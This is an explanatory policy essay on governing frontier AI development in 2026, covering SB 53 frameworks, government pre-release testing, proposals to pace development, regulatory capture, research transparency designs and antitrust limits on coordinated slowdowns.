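SB 53's weakness is that companies write their own frameworks. The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so a developer can lower its risk of breaking the law by promising less or by keeping its promises vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute was about ambiguous wording on when those safeguards applied.

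Otherwise, there is little evidence about compliance. Companies published new and updated frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the rules affected what they wrote. Outsiders can't check the confidential reports that go to officials. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. Because there are so few large developers, the state may have to omit many details to keep readers from guessing which company had which incident.

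Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026. SB 53 may not last, because a White House proposal would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the text in July.

### When a test before release becomes permission to release

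An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to license models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

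Testing becomes a form of control when the tester, or someone who receives the results, can also stop the product. Without any threat from the government, a company that has seen a rival lose its best models for almost three weeks has good reason to submit its own early and to wait if officials seem unhappy, even if the framework lets it go ahead.

How much this slows releases depends on when testing starts. Thirty days is more than half the recent average of 56 days between OpenAI's flagship releases, but testing may add little or no delay if it starts while the company is still preparing a launch. The government's limits on release also leave internal use largely unrestricted, so a developer could keep a model internal for longer and use it to build the next one.

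The public can't check which of these is happening. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) says that the capability level at which the framework applies is classified, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. When a model comes out late, outsiders therefore can't tell whether testers found a fault, the company was behind schedule or officials had some other objection. When a model comes out on time, they can't tell whether it passed a demanding test.

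Secrecy affects developers unequally too. In early August the White House discussed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules remained private. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily plan a release around it. There is a good reason to hide some details, such as test questions, but it doesn't justify hiding how long a review may take or how a company can appeal.

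### Proposals to slow everyone at once

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would be useful even to people who don't want a slowdown yet, because governments can't impose one at short notice without a way to verify it.

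In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

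Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarise the five parts:

- Developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
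- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A powerful new model could not help develop its successor for 60 to 90 days.
- Regulators could stop a model from passing set levels of capability until its safeguards were strong enough.

Unlike the accord, this plan would both limit pace and raise scrutiny, and it would cover models the company never releases. Its most specific limit is the waiting period. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. But each generation could still be a larger advance than the last, and older models could keep working on research during the wait, so the capability thresholds would have to limit how far capabilities advance.

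Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. It bars a newly trained frontier model from capability research for 14 days, and it has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

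The article contrasts this with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google released them before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so they don't show how Google will respond. The test will be whether Google and OpenAI also slow their training in the months after the announcement, which outsiders may not be able to see.

Executives' statements that they would slow down if their rivals did are hard to interpret. A sincere promise fits the version of the two-firm game in which trust can lead both firms to choose care. But a firm that prefers haste whatever its rival does would also gain from making the promise if the rival believed it and slowed down. Restraint that rivals can quickly detect would be better evidence than a statement.

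Some critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race when it develops frontier models to set a good example, and that the standard it sets is still far too low. Amodei rejects a pause or ban because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

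Under the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, the government would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing assessors could answer Desai's question about who is qualified. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a similar difficulty. Its risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on prerequisites that it doesn't state, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

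The president opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin thinks compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support, but is more doubtful about strong limits on development. If Wiblin is right, disclosure requirements could become law well before limits on pace.

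### Whether calls for regulation are regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they wanted, without the government's permission or relief from antitrust law. He said liability for harmful products and customers' demand for predictable models already gave them reasons to be careful.

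The argument about permission is correct for each company acting alone, as Anthropic has since shown by delaying its own training run. But restraint by one developer may not achieve much. In Gan's model with three labs, it reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule did. Two companies could achieve more together, but coordinating would raise the antitrust problem. Google's progress also makes it doubtful that only two companies are at the frontier.

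Liability helps most with harms that a company can pay for. Being liable for a cyberattack that costs a customer a few million dollars gives a developer a clear reason to improve its safeguards. A catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter damage beyond that amount.

Sacks objects to testing before release because models would wait in a queue. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences. Whether a queue forms depends on how many tests the agency has the staff to run at once. The seven developers in Segreto's count together released a flagship model about every eight days in the first half of 2026. If each test took 30 days, about four would be in progress at any time. An agency able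 to run four or five at once could keep up, but one able to run only two would fall further behind every month. The worry is reasonable, since even METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

A company's self-interest does not necessarily count against its proposal. The common rule that Bueno de Mesquita thought companies might want would serve both them and the public. Regulatory capture is a problem when a rule protects leading companies without reducing much danger, for example by making it too expensive for a new company to reach the frontier.

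Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks only rich companies could afford the lawyers needed under Amodei's plan, and that they would end up writing the rules. He also objects that nobody would restrain the regulator. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies its heaviest duties, and the Frontier Act would scale its requirements to a company's revenue and resources, but a newcomer would still face the full burden as it caught up. Publishing the rules and the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to detect, which is another argument against the secrecy of the existing American framework.

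Amodei acknowledged the accusation in September and said that Anthropic had supported regulation despite it. Trump instead asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. But if the rules could bankrupt the companies, the companies would be unlikely to support them as a way to secure profits.

Sacks also claimed that METR was not independent because of its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for its work there, but payment is only one kind of connection. Desai's proposed rules would require evaluators to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start. Extending them to cover personal ties and donors would let readers judge Sacks's claim.

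### Publishing nearly all AI research

AI 2040, a scenario about how countries might manage advanced AI, includes a plan for the United States and China to slow development under an agreement that doesn't depend on either trusting the other. The plan would combine a limit on pace with far more disclosure than any existing law requires.

In their preferred version, total research transparency, companies would develop models only in special data centres that both governments monitor. Almost all algorithms, code and experimental results would be public. Anyone could buy computing time in these centres and run experiments on the latest models. The model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of the training data would stay secret. Separate data centres would serve ordinary customers.

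A cap of about one megabyte per second on information leaving the research centres would make it harder to steal a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, so copying it out at the full rate would take about 23 days. The cap alone would not prevent a slow theft, but the plan also includes a public copy of everything that leaves, which would give people a chance to notice the theft.

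The plan's proponents compared this with three alternatives:

| Design | Who sees the research | Rough share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure area, with edited reports for outsiders | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate with outsiders | 14% |
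| No large-scale AI research | Inspectors check that the research has stopped | Nothing new to leak |

The percentages are guesses, and the proponents say they are not security experts, but the reasoning is plausible. People who go home at night take ideas with them, so editing the auditors' reports prevents only some leaks. Most of the benefit of secrecy comes from confining researchers to the site, which few would accept.

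The main argument for openness is that governments would make better decisions if independent experts could examine the evidence. Under the other designs, officials would rely on a small group of auditors or on employees of the companies they regulate. Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. For instance, a company that gave up the ability to monitor its models' reasoning in exchange for better performance would have to share the gain with its rivals at once. This is Gan's argument for full publication, with an international limit added in case some competition remains. The limit matters because companies in the Intelligence Rising games usually raced even when all their research was public.

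However, published algorithms would help secret projects that ignore the agreement. The proponents accept this risk because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and they would also restrict the discovery of new algorithms. They concede that companies might avoid safety research likely to produce embarrassing results if they could not keep those results private. Nobody has tried anything like this plan with AI, and the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it because both would lose an advantage.

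### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a joint pause is a difficult case because it could count as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence. The ban on such agreements doesn't cover a company that slows down by itself.

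This conflicts with the models of races, many of which depend on each firm slowing because it expects the others to notice and follow. If one chief executive publicly offers to slow down when rivals do, and the rivals then slow down, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. Sharing detailed information about progress to prove compliance could create a further problem, since competitors can also use it to coordinate prices or products. An evaluator that told each company only whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace would reduce that concern, but the agreement itself could still be challenged.

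Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Felstead would extend an existing law on joint research to cover temporary, reviewable limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk. The law reduces damages for qualifying projects but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

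New guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and could issue new ones with a section on AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the withdrawal and later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is now a vice chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

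Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Their caution makes sense, because it can be hard to tell whether a pause protects the public or profits. But guidance shapes only what the agencies do, and does not stop private lawsuits such as the one the chatbot subscribers filed.

A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with one another. They could also lobby for it together, since American antitrust law generally does not punish joint requests for legislation. The accord has companies meet to develop safety standards, which is easier to defend than a joint pause but does not address pace.

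### How the designs ease the conflicts

Confidential reporting protects methods while letting someone outside the development team see the evidence. Its value depends on what the recipient can do. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to directors, who have a legal duty to the company. The EU's AI Office can investigate and fine companies. The US government has shown that it can stop a release but has not explained what would lead it to do so. In each case the public has to trust the recipient, which would be easier to justify if recipients published how many problems they had found and how companies had responded.

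Delaying publication works if the information loses its value to rivals before the public needs it. That may not happen with frontier models. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so capability results might need to stay private for roughly that long before they are of little use to followers. OpenAI releases a flagship about every two months, so it would already have replaced the model twice by the time the public read the results. Delay is better suited to faults in safeguards, which a developer can repair before anyone describes them publicly. OpenAI had weeks to extend its monitoring before the public summary of its gaps appeared.

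Developers can also publish safety evidence without publishing methods, which is roughly what SB 53 requires. This should work well for tests of whether a model refuses to help make a weapon, because the results give a rival little to copy. It is much harder when the danger is that AI is speeding up AI research, because evidence of that danger also measures the company's progress. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for that reason. A regulator could see the full measurements while the public learned only whether the company had passed an agreed threshold, although rivals would still learn something about the company's position.

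A common rule on pace addresses the pressure to hurry most directly, but it depends on the other designs, since someone must examine internal models to know whether developers are complying. It also has to cover enough developers. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If an American rule halved the speed of US developers while Chinese developers continued at their present speed, a lead of that size would last one to two years, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on American discoveries, which would then come more slowly. Governments could use that time to negotiate an agreement that included China, but the safety benefit of the American rule would shrink as Chinese developers caught up.
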